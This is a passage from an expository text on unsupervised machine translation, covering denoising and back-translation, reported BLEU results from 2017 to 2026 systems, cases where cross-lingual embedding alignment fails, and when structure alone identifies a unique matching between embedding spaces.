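The other group, Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), published *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*. Both groups used a network with an encoder, which turns a sentence into a series of vectors, and a decoder, which writes a sentence from those vectors word by word. The same encoder handles both languages. Its word embeddings have already been aligned, without a bilingual dictionary, so that "cheveux" and "hair" start out close together. (Artetxe's group started its alignment from numerals written the same way in both languages, a small departure from using structure alone.) If the encoder represents a French sentence in the same way as its English translation, the network can translate by encoding the French sentence and decoding it into English.

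The network first has to learn to write each language. One could train it to reproduce its input, but it would merely learn to copy words one at a time. Both groups therefore damaged the input. Artetxe's group swapped neighbouring words at random, while Lample's group dropped each word with a probability of 10% and shuffled the rest, moving no word more than three places. For a real sentence x and its damaged version C(x), training minimises

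−log P(x | C(x)),

so the network learns to put the words in order and fill the gaps. This is denoising, and here it does the job of the language model.

Back-translation uses nearly the same formula. The current system translates x into the other language, giving v(x), and training minimises

−log P(x | v(x)).

The damage to the input now comes from the system's own translation mistakes. The target x is always a sentence that a person wrote, so the network never learns to imitate bad output. Sentences in each language serve as the targets for translation into that language. As translation improves in both directions, the inputs for the next round improve too.

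Neither denoising nor back-translation is enough alone. On a standard set of news articles, Artetxe's group scored 9.98 translating French to English word by word. Denoising alone scored only 7.28, and adding back-translation raised this to 15.56. Back-translation without denoising would start from the output of a random network, and the system would learn to ignore its input and write any plausible sentence. When Lample and colleagues removed either technique from their 2018 neural system, the score fell to 0.0. The loss was smaller on simple captions, where their 2017 system dropped only about two points from English to French without back-translation. That system also used a discriminator, like the one used for words, to push the encoder to produce vectors that didn't reveal the language of the sentence.

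### How errors shrink, and how they persist

In the table above, "at hair roses" becomes "at pink hair" after two rounds and "with pink hair" after three. To see how this can happen, suppose the English text contains "a girl with pink hair is laughing". In the first round, the word-by-word system turns it into something like "une fille avec rose cheveux est riant". The network then trains to translate this bad French back into the original English. It learns to write "pink hair" when "rose" appears near "cheveux", and denoising has made it less sensitive to their order. But the bad French never contains "aux", so the network isn't trained to translate that word as "with".

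Meanwhile, the English-to-French direction trains on real French targets, many of which contain phrases like "aux cheveux roses". In the second round it may translate the same English sentence as "une fille aux cheveux roses rit". The French-to-English direction then trains with the natural French phrase as input and "with pink hair" as the target. The error has shrunk because real French text contains the correct phrase and not the wrong one.

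This remedy fails if the wrong translation is also a normal sentence. Lample and colleagues (2018) tracked the translation of a French sentence about a protein in ice cream that reacts with the tongue ("langue"). One of their systems first produced "responds with the language and pH neutral" and, after four rounds, "reacts with the language to a neutral pH". The grammar improved, but the wrong word remained. "Langue" can mean either "tongue" or "language", and the initial dictionary gave "language" a probability of 0.92 and "tongue" only 0.0005. A dictionary learned from translated text also ranked "language" higher, but its probability for "tongue" was about fifteen times as high as in the initial dictionary.

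Artetxe's system translated "octobre" as "May" in one sentence, and 1,073 deaths as 1,064. Errors like these could persist through training. If a system consistently exchanged October and May in both directions, "in May" would become "en octobre" and then "in May" again, so back-translation would not correct the error. The language model would do little to correct it either, since both months occur in similar sentences. Lample's group chose its training settings by translating sentences into the other language and back and measuring BLEU against the originals. This worked well in practice, but a consistent exchange would not lower the score.

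### Phrase tables and pretraining

In 2018 both groups got much better results from an older technology, phrase-based translation. Its central component is a phrase table, which lists possible translations of short phrases with their probabilities. To translate a sentence x, the system looks for the sentence y that maximises P(x | y)P(y), where the phrase table supplies the first factor and a language model the second. Normally the phrase table comes from translated text. Instead, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation*, learned embeddings for phrases of up to three words, aligned them across languages, and converted cosine similarities into probabilities. Phrases matter because words don't always correspond one to one (Spanish "vendrá" means "he will come").

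Back-translation then improved the table, raising the French-to-English score of Lample's 2018 system from 17.5 to 26.2 after one round and 27.2 after four. A phrase-based system can go wrong in far fewer ways than a neural network, and its language model stays fixed while the translations improve. Adding the phrase-based system's translations to a neural system's training data improved the German results further.

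The next advance was to pretrain the neural network before training it to translate. *XLM*, the model introduced in *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019), learns from text in both languages by predicting hidden words from the words around them. The trained network provides the starting values for the encoder and decoder, which are then trained with denoising and back-translation. This scored 33.4 from English to French, compared with 13.0 when the starting values were random. *MASS* (2019) hides a continuous stretch of about half the sentence and trains the encoder and decoder together to restore it. It then needs only back-translation, and it scored 37.5.

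The table gives BLEU scores on the news test sets of the annual WMT translation competition, from 2014 for French and 2016 for German. The last two rows show systems trained on translated text.

| System | English–French | French–English | English–German | German–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word (Lample and colleagues) | 6.3 | 10.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
| Neural, 2017 (Artetxe and colleagues) | 15.1 | 15.6 | – | – |
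| Neural, 2017 (Lample and colleagues) | 15.1 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 13.3 |
| Phrase-based, 2018 (Artetxe and colleagues) | 26.2 | 25.9 | 18.2 | 23.1 |
| Phrase-based, 2018 (Lample and colleagues) | 28.1 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 22.9 |
| Phrase-based and neural, 2018 (Lample and colleagues) | 27.6 | 27.7 | 20.2 | 25.2 |
| *XLM*, 2019 | 33.4 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 34.3 |
| *MASS*, 2019 | 37.5 | 34.9 | 28.3 | 35.2 |
| Best competition entry of the year, supervised | 35.8 | 35.0 | 34.2 | 40.2 |
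| Transformer (2017), supervised | 41.8 | – | – | – |

In less than two years, unsupervised systems caught up with the best French entries of 2014, though not with the best supervised system of 2017 or the German entries of 2016. Some of this progress came from shared spelling rather than structure. The later neural systems split words into pieces and used one list of pieces for both languages, so names, numbers and similarly spelled words linked the languages from the start. When Lample and colleagues (2018) instead trained the embeddings of the pieces separately for each language and then aligned them, English-to-French BLEU fell from 25.1 to 22.0, so most of the ability remained, at least for two related languages written in the same alphabet.

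### Accidental translations in the training text of language models

Large language models have since taken over much of this work. They learn to predict the next piece of text across many languages at once, which supplies both a language model and a shared starting point. Many of them translate well although nobody deliberately trained them on translations. Researchers call such translation "zero-shot" if the prompt contains no examples and "few-shot" if it contains a few, but in either case the training text may still have contained translations.

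In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations in the training text of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model. Only 0.34% of the passages contained a sentence together with its translation, but they included more than 30 million pairs across 44 languages. Some pairs were in the format that researchers use in prompts, where the name of the language and a colon come before each sentence. A separate translation system scored 37.3 BLEU when trained on 3.3 million of the French–English pairs, close to the 38.1 it scored when trained on as many pairs from a standard collection.

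The team then trained smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations, and tested them on translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without examples in the prompt. Removing the passages cut the average score from 12.5 to 5.1 for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only from 24.0 to 22.2 for one with 8 billion. Larger models may need fewer translated pairs, or they may make better use of what the filter missed. Some evidence supports the second explanation. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on supposedly English-only text still scored 17.3, but it could translate only from languages written in the Latin alphabet, where stray foreign text and similar spellings could help.

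Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, training models with 1.35 billion parameters on English together with French, German or Spanish. Removing all documents that contained more than one language, about 2% of the total, cut the average score from 22.3 to 9.8. Putting back only the documents with translations, roughly a seventh of those removed, raised it to 20.2. Putting back instead the documents that mixed languages without translating, which were five times as numerous, raised it to only 12.4.

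A model trained without the mixed documents translated "his kids and his wife" as the German for "his family and his wife". Its performance on reading and reasoning tests across languages hardly changed. This looks like coarse alignment, in which the model gets the general meaning right but often gets individual words wrong. Even the score of 9.8 doesn't measure structure alone, because each prompt contained five example translations and the languages share an alphabet and many words.

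On the same French and German test sets, these models scored between 5.0 and 15.3 without mixed documents, far below *XLM* and *MASS*. They were weaker translators in general, scoring only between 16.2 and 28.6 even when trained on the full text. Still, the gap suggests that learning to predict text in two languages can't replace back-translation, which trains a system directly on translating.

Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested whether a model can learn to translate from text that has the same content in both languages but does not pair the sentences. They added millions of Indonesian and Chinese sentences and their English translations to a mostly English training text. In one version they put each sentence next to its translation, and in another they shuffled the English sentences. From Indonesian to English, the model scored 27.48 with paired sentences and 14.69 with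 shuffled ones. It scored 5.92 when the training text included the Indonesian and Chinese sentences but not their English translations. Having the same content in both languages therefore seems to help even without pairing, but pairing helps much more. From English to Indonesian, the model scored 21.95 with paired sentences and 1.98 with shuffled ones. Each figure comes from a single training run.

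Spelling also provides links between languages that have little to do with the relations among words. In *Copy First, Translate Later*, Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) tracked a model with 1.7 billion parameters as it learned nine languages from text that did not deliberately include translations. The model first learned to copy, which gives the right answer when two languages share a word and often the wrong one otherwise. Asked for the French equivalent of German "irrtümlich" (mistaken), it kept the first three letters and wrote "irréparable". It began to translate words that had no tokens (words or parts of words) in common only after training on about 11 billion tokens. At the end of training, it translated 32.1% of test words correctly. The later ability could reflect shared structure, but the training text still contained some accidental translations.

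For this reason, fluent translation by a large language model is weak evidence about what structure alone can do. The model could have learned to translate by matching structure or from millions of translation pairs. The experiments that removed the pairs show that small models depend on them heavily, but nobody has repeated those experiments with models as large as current ones. The systems of 2017 to 2019, like the word-mapping methods, are less capable, but they provide better evidence of what structure alone can do.

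### Unsupervised translation today

Work on dedicated unsupervised systems continues on a smaller scale. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) train several systems for the same two languages, each with a different third language as an aid. They average the systems' predictions and use the resulting translations as new training pairs. This raised scores by an average of 1.7 points when translating from English and 0.67 points when translating into English on chrF, a 100-point scale that compares sequences of characters.

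Developers of large models increasingly add translations to their training data deliberately. *Massively Multilingual Adaptation of Large Language Models Using Bilingual Translation Data* (2025) reports that further training on translated text improved two Llama models, most clearly in translation. *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining* (2026) places whole documents next to their translations early in training, then switches to ordinary text. This improved both translation and general language understanding without increasing the total amount of training.

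Unpaired text remains valuable for languages with few translations. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) took models that already handled many languages and trained them further on Xhosa, a southern African language scarce in their training data. Xhosa text without translations, mixed with some English, French and German, brought most of the improvement in translation that paired sentences did. According to the paper, paired text may still matter during the original training. Adding a language to a model that already connects many others is also easier than connecting the first two.

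## When does translation without parallel text fail?

Most of the high scores so far come from experiments on a few European languages that used similar text for each language and the same software to produce both sets of vectors. When researchers varied these conditions, accuracy often fell to zero. This can happen because the two spaces have too little structure in common, or because the program fails to find a matching that the structure would support. Giving the program known translations can show which is the cause. If the Procrustes step then finds a rotation that works on the same vectors, the spaces had enough structure in common and the search failed. If accuracy stays low even with a good dictionary, no rotation fits the two spaces well, although a more flexible map might.

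### Two sets of English vectors

The clearest case of the search failing even though a suitable map exists involves only English. Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018), in *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, trained word vectors with five algorithms on two separate samples of the English Wikipedia, each with over 400 million words. They then used the adversarial method of Conneau's group to match English words with themselves. The method matched at least 99.2% of the test words when the same algorithm had produced both sets of vectors from different samples. It matched 0.0% for each of the ten pairs of different algorithms, even though both had used the same text. A suitable map existed for all ten pairs, since a Procrustes step with 5,000 known words scored between 96.7% and 99.9% on them.

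The algorithms give the clouds of vectors different overall shapes. For example, FastText vectors all point in roughly the same direction, while GloVe vectors are spread out, with rare words opposite the average vector. A discriminator can probably use such differences to tell the clouds apart under any rotation, so it gives little indication of which rotation is better. In training, the discriminator's error dropped quickly and the map never caught up, which fits this explanation. Centring and rescaling the vectors did not help. Hartmann and colleagues conjecture that the problem has a great many local optima. With a convex starting point, Grave's group matched 98.5% of words in a similar English test, which also suggests that the difficulty lies in the search.

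Unsupervised translation between languages can fail when different algorithms produce the two sets of word vectors. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) translated words from English to Spanish with 81.9% accuracy when both sets came from skip-gram, which predicts a word's neighbours from the word. Accuracy fell to 0.0% when the Spanish vectors came from CBOW, which predicts a word from its neighbours. Widening the context window from 2 words to 10 for one language lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point.

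### Distant languages

Søgaard and colleagues also tried the adversarial method on languages that Conneau's group had not tested. For comparison, they skipped the adversarial stage and started the refinement from words spelled identically in both languages. The last column shows how much the two spaces differ, using a measure explained below.

| Languages | Adversarial start (% correct) | Start from identical words (% correct) | Eigenvalue difference |
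|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8 | 52.6 | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 | 6.61 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 | 7.33 |

The three zeros occurred mostly because the search failed. About one run in ten succeeded for these languages, with an accuracy close to that for Turkish. Shortening the vectors from 300 numbers to 40 raised Finnish to 15.3% and Greek to 24.2% but lowered Spanish to 50.3%. More text did not help for Finnish, where vectors from 1.7 billion words still gave 0.0%.

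VecMap is more reliable than the adversarial method, but it has the same weakness. Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?*, tested it on 15 languages in all 210 directions. They scored each run by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 for a correct translation ranked first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, averaged over the test words. In 87 directions, including every one that started from Korean or Thai, VecMap failed, meaning that all five runs scored close to zero. With 500 known word pairs as a start, the same procedure never failed. From Finnish to Korean, the score rose from 0.000 to 0.192 with 500 pairs and 0.211 with 1,000. These scores are still low, so distant languages probably also have less structure in common.

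Some of that shortfall comes from poor vectors and has little to do with grammar. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, gave the program known translations throughout, which largely removes the search problem. Mapping English to Quechua, which has a tiny Wikipedia, gave a mean reciprocal rank of 0.066, versus 0.572 for Spanish. When they cut the Spanish text to the same size, about 409,000 words, Spanish scored 0.037 and Quechua 0.054. Even mapping English to English was not perfect until the smaller sample had a million sentences, or five million for rarer words.

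The case of Basque is less clear. Matching the amount and topics of the text reduced its gap to Spanish from 0.291 to 0.243, and replacing inflected words with their dictionary forms reduced it to 0.129. But this last step lowered both scores, and the gap narrowed because Spanish fell more, from 0.663 to 0.533, while Basque fell from 0.420 to 0.404.

Sentence translation shows the same decline. In *When and Why is Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Useless?*, Kim, Graça and Ney (2020) trained *XLM* systems on five language pairs. The BLEU scores below are for translation into English.

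| From | Unsupervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| German | 23.8 | 39.5 |
| Russian | 12.0 | 29.1 |
| Chinese | 1.5 | 26.2 |
| Kazakh | 2.0 | 10.3 |
| Gujarati | 0.6 | 9.9 |

*When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (Marchisio, Duh and Koehn, 2020) used a different system and reported scores of 0.2 from Sinhala and 0.4 from Nepali. Neither study isolates the effect of the script, because the languages with other scripts also differ from English in grammar, and several have less or worse text. The amount of text matters little for German, where the score with a million sentences per language was within about two points of the score with 100 million.

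### Text about different subjects

Søgaard and colleagues also ran the closest experiment to matching technical text with general text. They trained English, Spanish, Finnish and Hungarian vectors on parliamentary proceedings, Wikipedia and medical documents, using 1.1 million sentences of each, and tried every combination with English. For Spanish, the adversarial method worked in all three cases where both languages had the same kind of text. In the six mixed cases, such as English medical documents and Spanish Wikipedia, accuracy was close to zero. Finnish and Hungarian did badly even with matching text, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of subject matter. Limiting the amount of text also lowered English–Spanish accuracy on Wikipedia, from over 81% to 46.5%.

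Vulić and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with VecMap. Without known pairs, it again succeeded only for English and Spanish with matching text. With 500 known pairs, or identically spelled words, it found good solutions in every combination. The medical and general vectors therefore had enough structure in common to support a map, but the search without known pairs failed to find it. A model trained only on technical data may not align as well, for two reasons. The test words came from the general MUSE dictionaries, so the result concerns everyday words more than drug names. Medical documents are also prose and share many common words with parliamentary speeches, whereas a model trained only on molecules would have no such words.

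The parliamentary and medical collections consist of translated documents, so the cases with matching domains may have been unusually easy. Marchisio and colleagues (2020) used United Nations documents to separate the effect of translated content from the effect of domain. They trained complete translation systems on the same documents in both languages with the pairing removed, then on different halves of the collection, and finally on UN documents in one language and web pages in English.

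| Training text | French–English BLEU | Russian–English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| UN documents with sentence pairs (supervised) | 29.9 | 26.9 |
| Same UN documents, unpaired | 27.6 | 23.7 |
| Different UN documents | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| UN documents and English web pages | 3.9 | 0.7 |

It was therefore essential to use the same kind of text in both languages, while matching the content helped only a little. Using web pages for both languages gave scores of 22.4 from French and 13.8 from Russian, so the web pages themselves did not cause the failure.

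The French BLEU score of 3.9 came from an unlucky run. Across ten runs with UN documents and web pages, the initial dictionary was less than 0.1% correct five times and more than 15% correct the other five. A later run with a dictionary that was 17.1% correct led to a BLEU score of 17.4. Rerunning VecMap on the same vectors changed little, so the difference came from randomness in training the vectors. Even the best of these dictionaries was less than half as accurate as those from UN documents in both languages, which averaged 38.5%. In this experiment, the mismatch seems to have made the search unreliable and also lowered the accuracy it could reach when it succeeded. For Russian, no run produced a dictionary that was more than 0.1% correct.

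A smaller mismatch does less damage. When Kim and colleagues kept the English news but replaced the German news with political documents, the score fell from 23.3 to 11.5. With random web text instead, it fell to 18.4. For Russian, the scores were 11.9 with news, 2.3 with political documents and 6.9 with web text. Even the date and source of news matter. The system scored 1.9 from English to Chinese with English news from 2014 to 2017 and 28.6 million sentences of Chinese agency news from 1995 to 2008. It scored 15.1 with only 1.7 million sentences of Chinese web news from 2008 to 2018.

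In *Cross-Domain Bilingual Lexicon Induction via Pretrained Language Models*, Ding, Cao and colleagues (2025) used specialist text in both languages to look for English–Chinese translations of words from medicine, law and finance. From English, the adversarial method scored 0 in all three fields, while VecMap scored between 13.3% and 30.5%, compared with 32.4% for Wikipedia. Specialist vocabulary is evidently difficult even when both sides cover the same field, partly because there is less text and many terms are rare.

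### Measuring how similar two spaces are

The strictest way to check in advance whether two spaces are similar enough is to link each word to its nearest neighbours and test whether the two resulting networks are identical apart from the names of the words. Real languages generally fail this test. Søgaard and colleagues drew ten samples of frequent English nouns and compared each sample's network with that of its Spanish translations, and only one sample passed.

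They therefore proposed a graded measure based on the Laplacian of each network. This is a matrix with each word's number of links on the diagonal, −1 wherever two words are linked, and 0 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues summarise the shape of the network and do not depend on the order of the words. The measure is

Δ = Σᵢ (λ₁ᵢ − λ₂ᵢ)²,

where λ₁ᵢ and λ₂ᵢ are the i-th largest eigenvalues of the two networks. The sum stops once the eigenvalues of either network add up to 90% of their total. Three words linked in a chain have the eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and three words all linked to one another have 3, 3 and 0, so Δ is 4. Identical networks give Δ = 0, but so do some networks that differ.

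In the table of languages above, the adversarial method worked for every pair with a Δ below 4 and failed for every pair with a Δ above 5. The correlation between Δ and accuracy has a strength of 0.89, but this partly reflects whether the search succeeded. For scores from runs that start from identical words, the correlation is only 0.69. Both figures are based on eight language pairs.

Two other measures are common. Relational similarity applies representational similarity analysis to known translation pairs, correlating the cosines between words in one language with the cosines between their translations. Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which requires no pairs, is the largest gap between any point and its nearest neighbour in the other language's cloud, after the rotation that minimises this gap. Researchers approximate it in practice.

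These measures are poor at predicting smaller differences. In *IsoVec*, Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil in several ways and mapped them to English. Across 25 runs for each language, the correlations between relational similarity and accuracy were −0.03, −0.54 and −0.54, when they should have been positive. The other two measures did little better. All three may identify hopeless cases, but they can't yet replace a test with real translations. Relational similarity also requires a dictionary to choose the words, as does Δ in the way Søgaard's group used it.

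### Hidden help in the early successes

Some of the sentence-translation systems described as unsupervised also benefited from shared spelling. Artetxe, Ruder and colleagues argue in *A Call for More Rigor in Unsupervised Cross-lingual Learning* (2020) that any link through a shared writing system should count as a separate signal, because writing encodes a language and is not part of it. Even languages with different scripts share numerals, web addresses and some foreign names. This is presumably how identical spelling could provide a starting dictionary for English and Greek.

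Mapping separately trained word vectors depended less on such links. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) points out that many entries in the MUSE dictionaries have the same word on both sides, so a program could get them right by copying. The adversarial method did not benefit from this. From English to Spanish, it correctly translated 45.9% of the words that are spelled the same in both languages and 62.4% of those that are spelled differently.

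Similar text, such as Wikipedia in different languages, helped more. Kementchedjhieva and colleagues fitted a German–English map to known translations, first using word vectors from Wikipedia and then using vectors from less similar collections. Accuracy fell from 83.0% to 37.6% on names, but only from 69.0% to 64.0% on common nouns. For sentence translation, *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) acknowledges that its separate collections might contain comparable passages or even human translations.

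Researchers can also use labelled data indirectly, when they choose settings and runs. Kim and colleagues stopped training when BLEU on validation sentences no longer improved, and computing BLEU normally requires reference translations. Ding and colleagues reported the best of three runs of the adversarial method. If half of the runs fail, using a dictionary to choose the best one makes a method look much more reliable than it is.

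### Better starting points and small dictionaries

One response to these failures is to improve the first guess. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) attributes the 0% accuracy between English and Japanese to a first guess too poor for self-learning to improve. It proposes repeatedly reducing the number of dimensions to address this, which fits the better results for Finnish and Greek with 40 dimensions.

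Another approach is to change the vectors. *IsoVec* adds a term to skip-gram training that rewards similarity to the English space. The unsupervised version computes the cosine between every pair of the 2,000 most frequent words within each language, sorts the two lists of cosines, and rewards a high correlation between them. This makes the two distributions of similarities more alike without specifying which words correspond. The table shows the percentage of words translated correctly into English with VecMap.

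| | Bengali | Ukrainian | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in both languages, no known pairs | 13.2 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| News and English web text, no known pairs | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| News and English web text, known pairs | 10.5 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| News and English web text, no known pairs, extra training term | 13.5 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the last three rows, the English vectors also came from different software. Using known pairs still gave most of the original accuracy, so the zeros again come mainly from the search. Adding the extra term eliminated the zeros without any pairs, but only for fairly common words. On a second set of rarer words, accuracy with news and web text remained near zero.

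A few known pairs are a simpler remedy. For human languages they are nearly always available. According to Artetxe and colleagues (2020), the PanLex project has at least 200 words for each of 2,364 language varieties. A technical-only model would come with no such list. Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning*, doubt that a little supervision is always enough for a good result. Kim and colleagues found that a system trained on 50,000 German–English sentence pairs, supplemented by back-translation, beat an unsupervised system trained on 100 million sentences in each language.

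### Wrong answers that satisfy the training objective

A system can also meet its training objective perfectly and still translate wrongly, for example by consistently swapping October and May. Kim and colleagues studied this problem by inventing two languages, one written in small letters and the other in capitals, and training a system to translate between them by back-translation. The intended solution is to change the case of each letter, but copying each letter unchanged also recovers the original after a round trip. The system learned to change the case in all ten runs when the small and capital forms of each letter started with the same vector, but in only two of ten when they started with separate vectors. Every run reached a training error of zero, including the eight that had not learned to translate.

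## When does structure fix a single correct matching?

Even perfectly measured distances can fit several matchings equally well. Suppose a model's embeddings of four concepts lie at the corners of a rectangle, with A at (0, 0), B at (4, 0), C at (4, 3) and D at (0, 3). A second model has the same four concepts in the same arrangement, but without names. Each concept is at distances 3, 4 and 5 from the other three. Of the 24 possible matchings, four preserve all the distances: the correct one, one that swaps left and right, one that swaps top and bottom, and one that does both. No algorithm could identify the correct one from the distances alone.

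A fifth concept, E, at (1, 1) removes the ambiguity. It lies 1.41 from A, 2.24 from D, 3.16 from B and 3.61 from C, so only one of the 120 matchings of five concepts fits. At the centre of the rectangle, E would be 2.5 from every corner, and all four matchings would still fit. At (1, 1.5), it would distinguish left from right but not top from bottom. Frequencies can also rule out matchings. If A is more common than B, C and D in both models, the three wrong matchings fail even without E, because each pairs A with a less common concept.

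### Why matching distributions is not enough

Some methods, such as adversarial training, compare only the overall distributions of the two sides. Many more wrong answers fit unless something else restricts the map, because most distributions have measure-preserving automorphisms, which are invertible maps from a space to itself that move points but leave their distribution unchanged. The symmetries of the rectangle are special cases that also preserve distances. For a normal distribution with mean μ, one automorphism reflects every value x to 2μ − x.

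In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) describe a way to construct automorphisms for any independent coordinates with smooth distributions. For points spread evenly over a unit square, the method converts each coordinate to the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotates the result by any angle, and converts back. Rotation doesn't change the two-dimensional standard normal distribution, so the points still fill the square evenly. With a rotation of 45 degrees, the point (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0, 1.28), then (−0.91, 0.91), and finally (0.18, 0.82). A square has only eight symmetries that preserve distances, but this method gives a different automorphism for every angle.

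A natural remedy is cycle consistency, which requires a round trip to return each item to where it started. CycleGAN, a 2017 method that can turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras without paired images, trains a map G from X to Y and a map F from Y to X. The outputs of each must have the right distribution, and F(G(x)) must equal x. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, prove that this does not help. Let φ be an automorphism of X, and replace G with G∘φ (first φ, then G) and F with φ⁻¹∘F. Since φ leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged, the outputs still have the right distribution. The round trip also still works, because

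φ⁻¹(F(G(φ(x)))) = φ⁻¹(φ(x)) = x.

They also prove the converse, that any two perfect solutions differ by exactly one automorphism. So there are as many perfect solutions as automorphisms, and automorphisms exist whenever the distribution has a continuous part or two individual items have equal probability. The same problem occurs with words when back-translation consistently swaps October and May.

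Moriakov and his co-authors also trained a CycleGAN to translate a collection of handwritten digits into itself. The obvious solution is to leave every digit unchanged, but the networks tended to permute the digits, for example by swapping 2 and 6. In another experiment, they translated between two types of brain scan and then flipped the outputs horizontally. This raised the test loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, although it made the images far less similar to the true scans. Adding a penalty for changing the input made flipped outputs score much worse but barely improved the translations. Such a penalty also makes sense only if both sides have the same kind of data, and two separately trained embedding spaces do not.

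### Preferring the simplest map

Methods like CycleGAN nevertheless often work. In one well-known example, a network learned to turn pictures of handbags into shoes of a similar style. It could have turned striped bags into checked shoes and checked bags into striped ones while still satisfying both the distribution requirement and the round trip. In *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017) ask why it didn't, and answer that the correct map is usually the simplest one that gives the right distribution. They measure a map's complexity by the smallest number of layers a neural network needs to compute it. Exchanging stripes and checks would take extra layers, so a network barely large enough for the task can't learn to do it.

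Two parallel line segments, each covered evenly with points, illustrate how limiting a network's complexity can narrow the possible matchings. Infinitely many maps take one segment to the other and preserve the even spread, for instance by cutting the segment into pieces and rearranging them. A network with a single layer of two units can represent only two of these maps, one that keeps the order of the points and one that reverses it.

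Galanti and his co-authors also prove, in effect, that there are at most as many distinct simplest maps as there are distinct automorphisms of up to twice their complexity. This is because following one map forwards and another backwards produces an automorphism. The proof assumes that the function a network computes essentially determines its layers, an assumption they prove only for networks with one hidden layer.

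If the argument is right, adding layers should make unsupervised translation worse, which does not usually happen in supervised learning. The researchers tested this on photographs of faces. In the table, "mismatch" measures how far the outputs are from the target distribution, and "resemblance" is the cosine similarity between features of the input face and the output face.

| Layers | Male to female: mismatch | Male to female: resemblance | Blond to black hair: mismatch | Blond to black hair: resemblance |
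|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.301 | 0.467 | 0.365 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.269 | 0.214 | 0.287 |
| 8 | 0.091 | 0.103 | 0.092 | 0.240 |
| 10 | 0.094 | 0.106 | 0.097 | 0.106 |

Four layers were too few to produce convincing faces of the other group. With eight or ten, the faces were convincing but often no longer resembled the person in the input. Six layers gave the best compromise, but finding that number required testing different depths.

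A preference for simple maps doesn't help when several are equally simple. The four matchings of the rectangle are all rotations or reflections, and the reversed line segment is as simple as the correct one. Galanti's group mentions a network that turned cars in one pose into cars in the mirrored pose. *Estimating the Success of Unsupervised Image to Image Translation* (Benaim, Galanti and Wolf, 2017) proposes a way to detect this ambiguity without any known correct pairs. After training one map, they train a second to match the target distribution while differing from the first as much as possible. If the second map matches the target but differs greatly from the first, the data and the network don't determine which map is correct. If the second map stays close to the first despite this training, the first is also close to the correct map, provided that the network can approximate the correct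 map well.

Requiring the word mapping to be orthogonal is another strong preference for simplicity. It excludes the distorted maps from the square, but only if the two spaces have nearly the same distances.

### When the alignment map is unique

Researchers usually take the distances between embeddings as given, although two good models of the same data can produce different distances. In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (November 2026) proposed a distance that both models must share and worked out exactly when it determines the alignment map. They rely on two hypotheses.

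The first concerns the data. Apart from a little noise, the observations lie on a smooth, connected surface of limited extent, and data occur everywhere on it with a smoothly varying density. The noise must be small enough that the nearest point on the surface is always the point from which the observation came. The second hypothesis is that each model provides coordinates for this surface. Different data points have different embeddings, and one can move smoothly from embeddings to data and back. If f_a and f_b are the functions that turn the embeddings of models a and b into data points, the alignment map is

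A = f_b⁻¹ ∘ f_a.

For a simple case, suppose the data are positions along a road from kilometre 1 to kilometre 3. Model a represents the position x by x, and model b represents it by x². The points at kilometres 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings 1, 2 and 3 in model a, and 1, 4 and 9 in model b. In model b the second gap looks larger than the first, so no rotation or reflection aligns the two models. But we can turn the embeddings back into positions and measure along the road, and then both models give two gaps of one kilometre. This is the pullback distance, the length of the shortest path between two embeddings, measured after turning the path into data:

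d_a(z, z′) = d_M(f_a(z), f_a(z′)),

where d_M is distance along the surface.

The alignment map A preserves both the pullback distances and the distribution of the data. It is identifiable, meaning that no other map does so, if and only if the data have no symmetry other than leaving everything in place. If houses are spread evenly along the road, reversing the road is a symmetry, and we can't tell which end is which. If there are more houses near kilometre 1 than near kilometre 3, only one alignment fits. In general, any symmetry S that moves something gives another map that fits, f_b⁻¹ ∘ S ∘ f_a. Conversely, if a map T fits, then going from the data into model a, through T to model b and back to the data is a symmetry. If that symmetry leaves everything in place, T must be A.

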